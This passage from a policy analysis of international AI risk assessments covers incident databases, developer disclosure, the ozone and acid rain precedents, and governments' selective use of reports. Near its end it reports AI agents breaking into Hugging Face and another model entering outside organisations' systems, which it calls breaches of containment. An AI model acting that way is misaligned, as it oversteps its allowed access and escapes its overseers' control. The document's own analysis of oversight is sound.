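Panels also need data on what happens after AI systems are deployed. The UN panel points to incident databases maintained by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but the databases' totals are not comparable.

The OECD's monitor searches the news and uses an AI model to classify summaries of about 1,000 events a day as incidents, where AI led to harm; hazards, where it plausibly could have; or unrelated events. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT tracker uses AI to classify 1,600 incidents from the separate AI Incident Database by cause, type of harm and severity. That database relies on submissions, so it misses events that nobody submits.

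*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives two daily rates for the OECD's monitor, about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and an average of 30 in another. The OECD would need a little over five months at the lower rate, or less than two at the higher one, to log as many entries as MIT's tracker holds. Neither rate would show that the OECD had found more harm, because both include hazards. The monitor may also count a long-running story twice, since articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry.

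Trends need similar care because the OECD changed its method in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* also tracks each of 14 themes by its share of coverage, which can fall even as the number of reports on that theme rises. If health reports went from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, their number would rise by 50% while their share halved.

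The AI classifiers are another source of error that panels would share. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared the tracker's classifications with experts' consensus on 10 incidents. Even if the tracker had matched the experts on all 10, its true error rate could be as high as 26%. The OECD uses OpenAI's models to decide what counts as an incident, even for events that involve OpenAI. This doesn't necessarily bias the results, but reclassifying a sample with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

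Company reports could eventually fill some of the gaps. But TIME notes that reporting rules in the EU and California cover only the most serious incidents, so panels will still depend on journalists and volunteers for the rest.

### What developers choose to disclose

Panels can't share evidence that none of them received. If a company runs 20 safety tests and releases only the five most reassuring results, two panels that share everything will agree on the same incomplete picture.

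The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats this as a basic problem in measuring AI. It writes that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", despite some legally required disclosures. Developers also largely design the safety tests for their own models and set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a release. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which go through standardised, independent assessment.

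Climate panels never faced this problem to the same degree. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, points out that the IPCC relies mostly on public and academic research, while industry controls most of the data on AI's effects. A review of major developers found that they published almost no information on those effects. By 2022, over 70% of new AI PhDs were also going to industry, so panels often have to ask companies for people as well as data.

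Some methods require a company's help. For example, researchers can train a program to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answers are honest, but for a closed model they need access that ordinary users don't have. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for this access may hesitate to criticise the company, which would weaken the institute's independence even if it never shared a draft with anyone.

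Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. Detailed access could help a thief copy a model, and a full account of how testers got past its safeguards would help criminals get past them too. Testers also need secrecy to keep their questions out of training data, but a closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, where the developer could see the questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect the privacy of both sides, and that current methods do particularly little for the testers.

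### Annexes, access rules and registers

Several arrangements could widen what panels see without making everything public. Most of them are still proposals as far as AI is concerned.

| Arrangement | What exists | What is only proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential annex | The EU's AI experts can receive company information through the European Commission and must keep it secret | An annex that several assessment panels could read |
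| Common access rules | EU law on sharing chemical data, with the platform due by 2029 | Rules on what testers share with each other, and equal access for panels |
| Register of excluded studies | Lists of excluded studies in many medical reviews | A similar list in AI assessments |

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from the Canadian government's AI safety institute, proposes a basis for confidential sharing. Testers would decide separately what to tell the public, what to tell trusted bodies such as governments and the network's members, and what to tell the developer. If they can't safely publish test questions about weapons or hacking, they would explain how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps give invented examples. Jackson and colleagues also call for tiered disclosure in their workshop paper on risk models.

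The public can't check a finding that rests on a confidential annex. Companies' unpublished studies caused distrust for the same reason in the glyphosate dispute. It would help if at least two panels read the same annex and each wrote its judgement before seeing the others'. The public reports could then state which findings depend on confidential results.

Common access rules would prevent one panel from receiving evidence that another is denied. Thurnherr (2025) proposed that the British and American institutes share some categories of information with the other members of an international network, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Such rules would need the support of governments as well as scientists, since the US government later asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute for a time.

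A register of excluded studies would be the easiest to start. Reviews by Cochrane, an international network that summarises medical research, list studies that readers might expect to find and explain why the reviewers left them out. Neither of the two big AI reports appears to have such a list. If both did, an official comparing the reports could see whether a panel had rejected a study, missed it, or finished writing before it came out.

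However, a panel cannot list a test it never heard about. From November 2027, EU chemicals law will require companies to notify the authorities of the safety studies they commission, which will make unwelcome results harder to hide. Similarly, after their first joint exercise, the AI institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results, but this would cover only their own tests. For companies' tests, governments would probably have to require notification by law, before the companies know the results.

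## Is one joint assessment better than several?

Panels that share evidence could also write a joint assessment. Scientists studying the ozone layer did this in the mid-1980s, and supporters of a single body often treat that assessment as a model. A few years earlier, American and Canadian scientists tried to write joint reports on acid rain, but the effort broke down over two questions about lakes. Researchers have since proposed both joint and separate assessments for AI.

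### The ozone assessment of 1986

In the 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues recount how various national and international bodies tried to estimate the damage. One assessment, sponsored in 1981 by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and US agencies, estimated a loss of up to about 15% by the middle of the 21st century if emissions were not reduced.

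The early estimates varied widely because computers were slow and chemists were still working out how fast the important reactions happen. Suppose another body had projected a loss of 5%. Both bodies would have agreed that CFCs destroy ozone and that more emissions mean greater losses, which was most of what a government needed to know. But a CFC manufacturer could have truthfully said that the experts' estimates differed threefold. In the early 1980s, such differences drew attention away from what the assessments had in common.

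Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, and others merged these efforts into one international assessment, which the WMO and the UN Environment Programme published in 1986. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part. The ozone assessments of the 1980s drew on scientists from government, universities and industry, according to a conference abstract published by AAAS (2012), so manufacturers could not easily dismiss them as the work of outsiders. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits CFCs, in September 1987.

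Edward Parson, in the 2003 history *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, credits authoritative assessments with limiting what people could plausibly argue in the policy debate. In Parson's account, an assessment could make governments act on scientific claims they had previously ignored. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) also judged the ozone assessments especially effective at informing decisions. It attributed this partly to a clear mandate and consistent support from those who had requested the assessments. Separate panels could have had both advantages too, so their success is not purely an argument for merging.

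It is hard to tell how much the joint assessment contributed to the treaty. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which might have moved governments to act anyway. Action was also easier because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. A joint assessment can remove one excuse for delay, but it doesn't lower the cost of acting. Nearly everyone burns fossil fuels, and governments have done far less about climate change than about ozone, even though the IPCC has given them a common reference since 1990.

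### Why the acid rain groups broke down

The United States and Canada set up joint work groups on acid rain in August 1980, under a *Memorandum of Intent* on cross-border air pollution. The first group was to assess the damage and propose how much to reduce the pollution falling on sensitive areas. A second would calculate the emissions cuts needed to achieve this, and a third would turn those cuts into treaty options. The groups worked under a committee led by the two countries' foreign ministries and had until January 1982 to report.

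The first group's answer would therefore largely determine the treaty's cost. The United States expected to pay more of it because more sulphur travelled north across the border than south, as *Acid rain clouds US and Canadian relations* explains. A 1979 joint study had traced over half of the sulphur pollution in eastern Canada to American smokestacks, according to Multinational Monitor's *Acid Rain Douses Canada-U.S. Ties* (1982).

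Riordan, who worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency and co-wrote the first group's final report, gives an account from the American side in *Acid Deposition*. The groups agreed on much, including how much each country emitted, what it would cost to emit less, how accurate the regional pollution models were, and how little anyone knew about the effects on crops and forests. They also agreed that sulphur from the air had probably acidified some lakes in both countries. They disagreed about how many lakes it had affected and how much sulphur a lake could tolerate.

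| Question | Canadian scientists | American scientists |
|---|---|---|
| How many lakes has acid rain affected? | Extrapolate from the lakes already studied, because soils and rocks are similar across the region | Don't extrapolate, because soils vary within the region and nearby smelters had polluted many of the lakes studied |
| How much sulphate can lakes tolerate? | Limiting sulphate in rain and snow to 20 kg per hectare a year would protect all but the most sensitive lakes | No single limit is safe; estimate how many lakes would be acidic at each level from 10 to 40 kg |

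The Canadians had found acidic lakes where more than 25 to 35 kg fell each year and none where less than 20 kg fell, but the Americans pointed out that some Scandinavian lakes seemed to be acidic at only 10 kg. Researchers had so far found fewer than 180 strongly acidic lakes in the northeastern United States and fewer than 100 in Canada. They had found them mostly by looking in places with known problems, so those lakes could not show how common the problem was elsewhere.

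Later evidence partly supported each side. Nixon and Curran (1998), writing for Canada's parliament, cited surveys indicating about 14,000 acidified lakes in Canada, so the Canadians were right that the damage extended far beyond the lakes then known. ("Acidified" is probably a broader category than the earlier count used.) Extrapolation could also go too far, though. A 1980 Canadian government study warned that 48,000 lakes would become sterile by the end of the century without controls on acid rain. Nixon and Curran also noted that the most sensitive waters might need a limit of 12 kg, counting dry deposition as well as rain and snow. This fits the American view that the risk rises gradually, although the Canadians had made an exception for the most sensitive lakes.

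The American proposal was better suited to an assessment because a table of the number of acidic lakes at each level of pollution would have let governments decide how many lakes they were willing to lose, whereas a single target makes part of that decision for them. But the first group had been told to propose reductions, and the Canadian government wanted a figure it could negotiate with. In February 1982, Canada proposed that both countries halve their sulphur dioxide emissions by 1990, which would have kept sulphate in rain below 20 kg. The Reagan administration rejected the proposal that June.

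John Roberts, Canada's environment minister, then accused the Americans of "foot dragging and interference in the development of scientific information". Riordan presents the dispute as a scientific one, and the American objections were reasonable on their merits. They also suited an administration that opposed expensive controls, so the two motives are hard to separate. Riordan concluded that the less the public agrees about what to do, the more scientific certainty a decision requires.

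The countries took almost nine more years to reach an agreement. In 1986 two special envoys wrote a joint report that called acid rain a serious problem crossing the border in both directions. But the report gave each country's view of the science in a separate section (Alm 2023, *United States and Canada Issue a Joint Report on Acid Rain*). The United States passed a law to cut emissions in 1990, and the two governments signed an air quality agreement in March 1991.

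The United States and Canada already had a standing body that could have done the research. The International Joint Commission, created by a 1909 treaty on shared waters, had investigated air pollution before. Temby and Munton explain in *The International Joint Commission and Air Pollution* that the two governments kept it out of acid rain research amid concerns that it was overstepping its role.

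The commission's earlier record suggests it might have reached a single answer, though perhaps not a purely scientific one. In 1931 it reported on a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged farms in Washington State. The farmers had demanded $750,000, and the company wanted to pay little or nothing. The commission estimated the damage at $350,000, close to the midpoint, which Temby and Munton describe as more of a political compromise than a scientific finding. A reader who sees only a joint figure can't tell whether the experts calculated it or chose it as a compromise.

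The ozone and acid rain cases differ in too many ways to prove a general rule, but the difference in what governments asked of the scientists seems important. The ozone scientists mainly had to describe what CFCs would do, while the acid rain scientists had to help set the terms of a treaty between two governments with opposing interests. A joint AI panel would probably find it easier to estimate how often safeguards fail than to agree on the failure rate at which a government should ban a model.

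### The case for two AI reports

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that no single body could do everything an AI assessment needs to do. They drew on a July 2024 workshop held by researchers at Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. At the time, only the interim edition of the Safety Report was out, and governments were still negotiating whether to create a UN panel.

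Their argument is based on several conflicts between aims. Governments are more likely to accept findings that they helped write, but involving them slows the work and may weaken the text. Many countries care more about AI's benefits than about the dangers of the most advanced systems, so a report limited to those dangers may not interest them, while a broader one covers more topics that could cause deadlock. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects quality but excludes much of the newest evidence, which companies often keep to themselves.

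Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would bring governments and scientists together to write a broad report every few years, covering benefits as well as risks. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, with governments limited to tasks such as endorsing its list of questions. The paper compares three existing UN-linked bodies as possible models for the first report:

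| Body | What governments do | How well it would suit AI, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | Approve the summary line by line | The best model for political support, but slow and perhaps too ambitious |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | Help set the scope and approve the summary in less detail | More flexible and open to a wider range of sources, but less consistent and less relevant to policy |
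| UNSCEAR (radiation) | Supply data and comment on drafts, without approving them | Less suitable, because AI changes faster than radiation science and affects more countries' interests |

The second report would need a permanent host. Pouget and colleagues considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council. They rated the institutes' network "strong" on its ability to withstand political disputes, partly because it had few members and they focused on technical work. That rating now looks too high, because the US government later asked American companies, for a time, to withhold new models from Britain's institute. They rated the International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, higher on independence and inclusiveness, but its funding often depends on individual projects.

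The two reports would be loosely linked. The UN and the host could sign a memorandum in which the UN formally requested the expert report each year and explained how it would use it. They could also attend each other's meetings as observers, hold joint events, and share advisers or staff. Pouget and colleagues warned that tying the publication dates together could delay the expert report, and that pressure to make the findings match could compromise its independence. If the UN relied on the expert report alone, some governments might feel excluded and reject both.

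The paper concedes that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable. It therefore argues for two reports based on what each would add. The paper had 24 authors, who did not necessarily agree with every point. One of them, Robert Trager, also co-wrote the 2025 Oxford proposal, which would have put independent experts and a council of governments in the same UN body.

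### What the UN built instead

The UN panel is quite different from the one that Pouget and colleagues recommended. Its scientists publish every year, and governments do not approve the text, so it resembles the radiation committee more than the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a purely scientific process at the UN because they feared that its reports would include too little about AI's dangers and still not win the political support that comes from involving governments.

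The panel's first year gives some support to the worry about content. Its report mentions biological misuse only briefly, though this is partly because the panel's mandate is non-military. But the UN has moved faster than the paper expected. The panel finished its first report within months and published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in that September.

It is too early to judge the panel's political support. The panel can claim a standing that the Safety Report lacks, because the General Assembly appointed its members and its mandate covers what AI could do for poorer countries. But voting for the panel's members commits a government to much less than approving its findings would.

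Governments therefore have two reports led by scientists, but not the slower, government-approved report that Pouget and colleagues thought would build the most support. The expert report also lacks the permanent international host they wanted. Britain still runs its secretariat, an arrangement they had suggested keeping only until another process was ready.

The Safety Report and the UN panel show some coordination, since Bengio helps lead both and the 2026 Safety Report was narrower partly to complement the panel. It is unclear whether they have also signed a formal agreement like the one Pouget and colleagues proposed.

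A report can influence a UN process without a written agreement. In 2006 the British government published the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, and the UN used it in its own work. A written agreement would still show outsiders what the two AI bodies share. At present, readers can see that the same people took part in both, but not whether they discussed the findings with each other before publication.

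### A consensus led by a conference

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the 2025 Safety Report, thinks both kinds of report leave a gap. His paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Bommasani considers the Safety Report the best summary available but thinks it should only summarise evidence. He proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew over 16,000 people in 2024, organise the search for consensus.

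The proposal starts with small trials. A standing group would work on contested questions throughout the year, and the conference could accept papers aimed at resolving them. Researchers would also debate in public and answer surveys before and after the meeting. Suggested topics include which tests of AI models are good enough to use in law, and whether governments should use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models to regulate. The Biden administration set such a threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but researchers disagree about how well computation indicates risk.

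These are good topics for NeurIPS because its attendees know the subject. The conference would be a poor place to settle how much AI helps someone make a biological weapon or how it affects young workers' jobs, since few virologists or labour economists attend. AI companies also help fund the conference and employ many attendees. Bommasani suggests managing this with conflict-of-interest rules like those for peer review, but such rules work better for a few reviewers than for a survey of thousands. The organisers could at least publish company employees' answers separately.

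Bommasani disagrees with Pouget's group about whether parallel efforts help. Bommasani thinks they are generally useful in research but may harm consensus-building, because separate groups can settle on different positions. This is a fair objection if governments mainly need one clear answer. But if only one group forms the consensus, there is no second group to notice its mistakes. The surveys would reduce this problem if people answered the first one privately, before the debate, and the organisers published how the answers changed.

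The proposal predates the UN panel. In a footnote added later, Bommasani wrote that the panel's function was still unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might have jeopardized its role. The panel has since published a report, so the claim that nobody else is trying to form a consensus is now weaker. However, "broad consensus" among 40 people is weak evidence of what thousands of other researchers think, which a well-designed survey could measure.

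### More checks, but more excuses

Adding panels makes it less likely that most of them will be wrong but more likely that at least one will be. Suppose each panel has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe, and their mistakes are independent.

| Number of panels | Chance that at least one is wrong | Chance that a majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
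| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |

A government that follows the majority does much better with five panels than with one. But having five panels also makes a government that wants to justify inaction four times as likely to find one that mistakenly supports doing nothing. If all the panels rely on the same flawed study, the extra ones make little difference in either case.

The strongest evidence for having several bodies comes from cases where one of them failed. American and Californian scientists warned planners about high sea levels that the IPCC had left out of its main range. When a court suspended the decisions of the reconstituted federal vaccine committee, doctors could already turn to the paediatricians' schedule. In both cases people had another source to consult, though neither source was right about everything.

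The summary of a single assessment can also be flawed, even when the science behind it is sound. The American acid rain research programme published an interim assessment in September 1987. According to Riordan, its executive summary caused considerable controversy because it differed in substance and tone from the scientific chapters. Officials who read only the summary would have needed a second assessment to notice the discrepancy.

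Another reason to keep more than one body assessing AI is that either of the present ones could lose its support. The UN panel depends on the General Assembly's continued backing, and the Safety Report depends on Britain's. If each had a one-in-five chance of closing within five years, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing both would be 4%.

The main drawback of a second body is that it takes up more of experts' time, which is scarce because companies employ so many of the people who understand the newest models. Two panels might also ask the same company for the same confidential data. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect such data, remove sensitive details and pass it on. One intermediary could serve both panels, so that companies answered each question once and neither panel got a more favourable selection of data.

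For now, two reports seem better than one, provided that their writers explain the differences between them. They could start with the editions that may appear within weeks of each other in mid-2027. If both used the same cut-off date for evidence and the same definition of loss of control, readers would face fewer false conflicts. The two groups could write their conclusions separately, then publish a short joint list of where their findings differ and why. The acid rain scientists could have done much the same by printing the Canadian target next to the American table of lakes.

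## What stops governments from choosing the assessment that suits them?

When several bodies assess the same risk, a government can cite whichever one supports what it already wanted to do. It can also influence the findings earlier, by choosing who writes an assessment or what it may cover. These are forms of selective use, which means citing, commissioning or rejecting assessments according to the policy they support. A few laws make selective use harder, mostly by forcing governments to explain themselves, but none prevents it.

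### Five methods

| Method | How it works | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Picking members | An official appoints experts whose views are already known | Ukraine complained that a Russian nominee to the UN panel had close links to the Russian state |
| Narrowing the question | The mandate leaves out an awkward subject | The General Assembly kept the UN panel away from military AI |
| Timing a rival report | A government publishes when nobody has time to answer | No clear case yet |
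| Quoting selectively | A speaker repeats one accurate sentence and omits the next | The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in would suit this well |
| Refusing to endorse | A government comments on a report but does not back it | The United States and the 2026 Safety Report |

A government can most easily pick members who suit it when one official controls every appointment, as when the US energy secretary chose five critics of mainstream climate science. This is much harder on the UN's AI panel, where no more than two of the 40 members can share a nationality. Even so, Ukraine abstained from the vote on the members and expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. National AI institutes are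 more exposed to government influence because most are part of government departments.

Narrowing the question is harder to spot, because readers can't see the findings that were never made. Governments can also have good reasons for doing it. They might never have agreed to a UN panel that could examine their weapons. But because the panel can't, a defence ministry will never have to answer a panel finding about its own AI systems.

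Timing affects honest reports too. The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Its September brief came out while world leaders were gathering in New York. Reports are more useful when officials are about to meet. A government that wanted to weaken a report's influence could publish its own assessment the evening before the meeting, and delegates would arrive with two documents and no time to compare them.

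The September brief shows how easy selective quotation would be. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also wrote that the brief "does not predict severe loss of control", and that this uncertainty is no evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. A campaigner could accurately quote the first statement and a company the second.

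There seems to be no clear public case yet of a government citing one of the two big international AI reports against the other. The closest case is DeepSeek's dispute with CAISI over how far the company's model lags, in which DeepSeek relied on its own estimate. Governments that dislike the assessments have mostly ignored them. President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", according to a POLITICO report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which mentions no assessment behind the remark.

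### Why the United States said no

In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the UN panel's members and, with Paraguay, voted against them. Its representative cited sovereignty and called the panel and the related Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

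About a week later Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control" (Common Dreams, 2026). Reaching Critical Will's *US Mission to the UN takes aim at human rights* lists a similar American position, that no international body can impose global rules that constrain AI.

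These objections are to an institution, and the Americans made them before the panel had published anything, so they can't have been rejecting an inconvenient finding. They weren't refusing every UN appointment either, since at the same meeting the Assembly appointed an American to a UN oversight body without a vote.

The panel has no power to regulate, and its mandate excludes prescribing policy. But the American worry has some basis, because the panel reports to a forum on AI governance and came close to recommending a UN platform for talks in its first report. Someone who thinks international AI rules would do more harm than good could reasonably see the panel as a step towards them. That would be a good reason to dispute its recommendations, but a weaker reason to object to scientists summarising research.

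None of this explains the American position on the Safety Report, which Britain commissions and the UN does not control. The 2025 edition listed the US Department of Commerce as a backer. Bengio confirmed that the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. The department did not explain why. It may have disliked the content, or the government may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it did with the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

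The refusal changed nothing in the text. Its main effect will come later, if an American official dismisses a finding by saying that the United States never accepted the report. Dismissing a finding in the 2025 edition that way would have been harder.

### Has the UN panel shown its independence?

Doubts about experts' independence give governments a convenient reason to reject findings they dislike. On 8 July 2026, a week after the UN panel's first report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown that it was independent of states or industry (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*).

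They point out that the panel names its donors but does not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. It also has not published its members' interests or explained how it decides what to write when members disagree. They say none of this is evidence of capture, but they object that the panel asks for trust without providing a way to check that it is warranted.

Some safeguards already exist. The UN does not review or approve its scientific panel's findings, and panel members must disclose conflicts of interest, though not to the public. The IPCC also keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database.

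The critics are less convincing on the panel's priorities. They say it overemphasised catastrophic risk and the most advanced models, in line with the research interests of some leading members. But according to Xinhua, the report's seven subject areas include health, farming, the economy, human rights and child safety. The critics also object that the panel warns about developers testing their own products while relying on "developer-adjacent evidence", such as the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, which produced that measurement, is not a developer, but it often relies on companies for access to their models.

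Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they criticize the panel's missing procedures. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Britain urged members to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish the rules. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for those rules. They also want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, because the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the secretariat, has policy aims of its own. Governments had shared this worry. The Council on Foreign Relations article says they were unwilling to give that office the secretariat role and wanted to draw on several UN bodies.

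The critics have little obvious reason to want the panel to fail. Virginia Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed it, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network, whose fund also supported the panel. The panel does not appear to have answered them directly. On the day the report came out, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already called it "independent science, drawn from every region", but the critics consider that kind of assurance insufficient. Publishing how much each donor gave, the members' declarations and a few pages of procedure would take little effort and give governments one less excuse to ignore the panel.

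### Four restraints

| Restraint | Who enforces it | How a government can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Trade law on risk assessment | Other governments, through the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Keep the rule and put up with the penalty |
| Duty to answer expert advice | Parliament and voters, with some help from courts | Answer and do nothing |
| Alerts from the EU's AI panel | The European Commission | Close the alert |
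| Commitment in advance | Courts if it is in law, otherwise only voters | Set a threshold that nothing will reach, or delay the test |

Two other laws help in limited ways, but neither restricts which finished assessment a minister may quote. The American law on advisory committees lets judges act when officials stack a committee, and Article 30 requires EU agencies to explain their disagreements in public.

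### What trade law requires

Since 1995, a WTO agreement on sanitary measures has covered food safety rules and controls on pests and diseases. Under Article 5.1, governments must base these measures on an assessment of the risks to people, animals or plants. They can rely on an assessment by another country or an international body instead of doing their own. A government can therefore choose its assessment, but if another government complains, a WTO panel can examine whether the choice is justified.

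The most important case is the *Hormones* dispute, in which the United States and Canada challenged the European Community's ban on meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled that a government does not have to follow the scientific majority and may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources".

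Europe still lost, because most of its studies were about the hormones in general and did not examine residues in meat. One scientist advising the WTO panel, George Lucier, did estimate that of the roughly 110,000 women in every million who would get breast cancer, one would get it from eating meat from cattle treated with oestrogens. The Appellate Body considered this too little to support a ban, because Lucier had not carried out or supervised research on residues in meat. A government can rely on a minority view, but only if someone has studied the specific risk.

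The EU kept the ban anyway, and from 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs on up to about US$117 million and C$11 million of trade a year, respectively. In 2003 the EU revised the ban, citing new studies, and argued that the tariffs should end. The 2008 ruling in the resulting dispute, *Continued Suspension*, set out how reviewers should check a government's science. The right-hand column below applies the ruling's questions to a hypothetical ban on releasing the weights of some AI models.

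| Question for the reviewers | What a government would have to show |
|---|---|
| What is the scientific basis for the rule? | Which assessment it relied on, whether or not most experts agree with it |
| Does it come from a qualified source using rigorous methods? | That the authors know the field and followed methods others recognise as sound |
| Is the reasoning coherent, and does the evidence support the conclusions? | That a claim about biological weapons rests on tests of biological tasks, for example, and not on hacking scores |
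| Do the results justify the rule? | That the ban covers models like those tested, and not every open-weight model |

This is a fairly modest test because the reviewers do not ask which scientists are right, but they would catch a government that quoted one sentence from a report and ignored the evidence behind it.

The Appellate Body also criticised the WTO panel in the 2008 case for consulting two experts who had worked on JECFA's assessments of the hormones. The EU was disputing those assessments, so the experts were partly judging criticism of their own work. Anyone reviewing AI assessments would face the same problem, because few people know the field and many of them have worked on one of the reports.

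The judges could not settle whether the revised ban passed the test. In 2009, after more than ten years of litigation, the EU kept the ban in a deal with the United States. Europe agreed to import more hormone-free beef, and the Americans agreed to cut back their tariffs. Evading a ruling has been easier since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum because the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that loses a case can now appeal and leave it unresolved.

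The agreement would do little about AI even if it worked perfectly. It covers food, pests and diseases, and it applies only when a government adopts a measure that could affect trade. A rule like Article 5.1 would require a country to defend a ban on foreign models that rested on thin evidence, but it wouldn't apply to a country that ignored a well-supported warning, because there would be no measure to challenge. Much of the worry about selective use of AI assessments is about governments ignoring such warnings.

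### A duty to answer

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 covers inaction. An independent Climate Change Committee reports to Parliament on the country's progress by 30 June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October. The committee also recommends an emissions limit for each five-year period. Ministers can set a different limit, but they must publish their reasons.

Parliament and the press do most of the enforcing. Courts have helped enforce related duties, such as the duty to prepare adequate plans for meeting emissions limits. In 2022 and 2024, after campaign groups sued, the High Court ruled that the government's plans did not comply with the Act. A judge can require ministers to answer the committee but can't make them act on its advice.

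Ministers can therefore reply to the committee and carry on as before. They can also let it weaken. It had no permanent chair for about two years after June 2023, whatever the reason. A later Parliament can also repeal the whole Act, and in October 2025 the Conservatives promised to do so.

No government appears to have a similar duty to answer the Safety Report or the UN panel. Britain commissions the Safety Report, so it could easily start there. Ministers would have to accept each main finding and say what they will do, accept it and explain why they won't act, or reject it and cite better evidence. Under such a rule, the US Department of Commerce could still have refused to back the 2026 edition, but it would have had to say which findings it objected to, if any.

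### The EU panel's alerts

The EU went further and gave its scientists a formal way to raise an alarm, the qualified alert. The AI Act's scientific panel can use it to warn of a concrete risk or to report that a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority (31 votes if all 60 experts take part) and must set out the facts and reasons, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Requesting information from a developer takes only a third of the members, or 20, but the AI Office can refuse the request.

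The members of the European Commission's expert panel are fairly well protected from industry influence. They have no ties to AI providers, and Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that they make public declarations of interest. The UN panel's members have not made such declarations.

However, the alert obliges the Commission to do very little. The European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024) says that the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert, so it may also decline. Under the European Union's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks of receiving it, and must close it if it decides not to act. How much alerts restrain the Commission depends on whether outsiders find out that one was closed, and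 why.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to rely heavily on alerts to monitor models for a year, until its full enforcement powers began in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was nobody to send an alert for about ten of those twelve months.

The panel has influenced enforcement more quietly by contributing questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations, both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office found them insufficient and sent the requests, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The companies had to say how often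 their models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, describes this work and mentions no qualified alert, though it doesn't say there has never been one.

These incidents also raised doubts about whether the AI Office could act on a sound assessment. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act doesn't cover the testing of models, because it exempts research. If they are right, the office might lack the power to deal with a danger even if the panel had identified it correctly. The office is also short of staff, with only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk. In November, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers'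 claims, because the strictest duties depend largely on what developers themselves declare (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises their letter).

### Choosing the assessment in advance

A government could also bind itself before it knows the results by naming the assessment it will rely on, the finding that will count, and what it will do if the assessment contains that finding.

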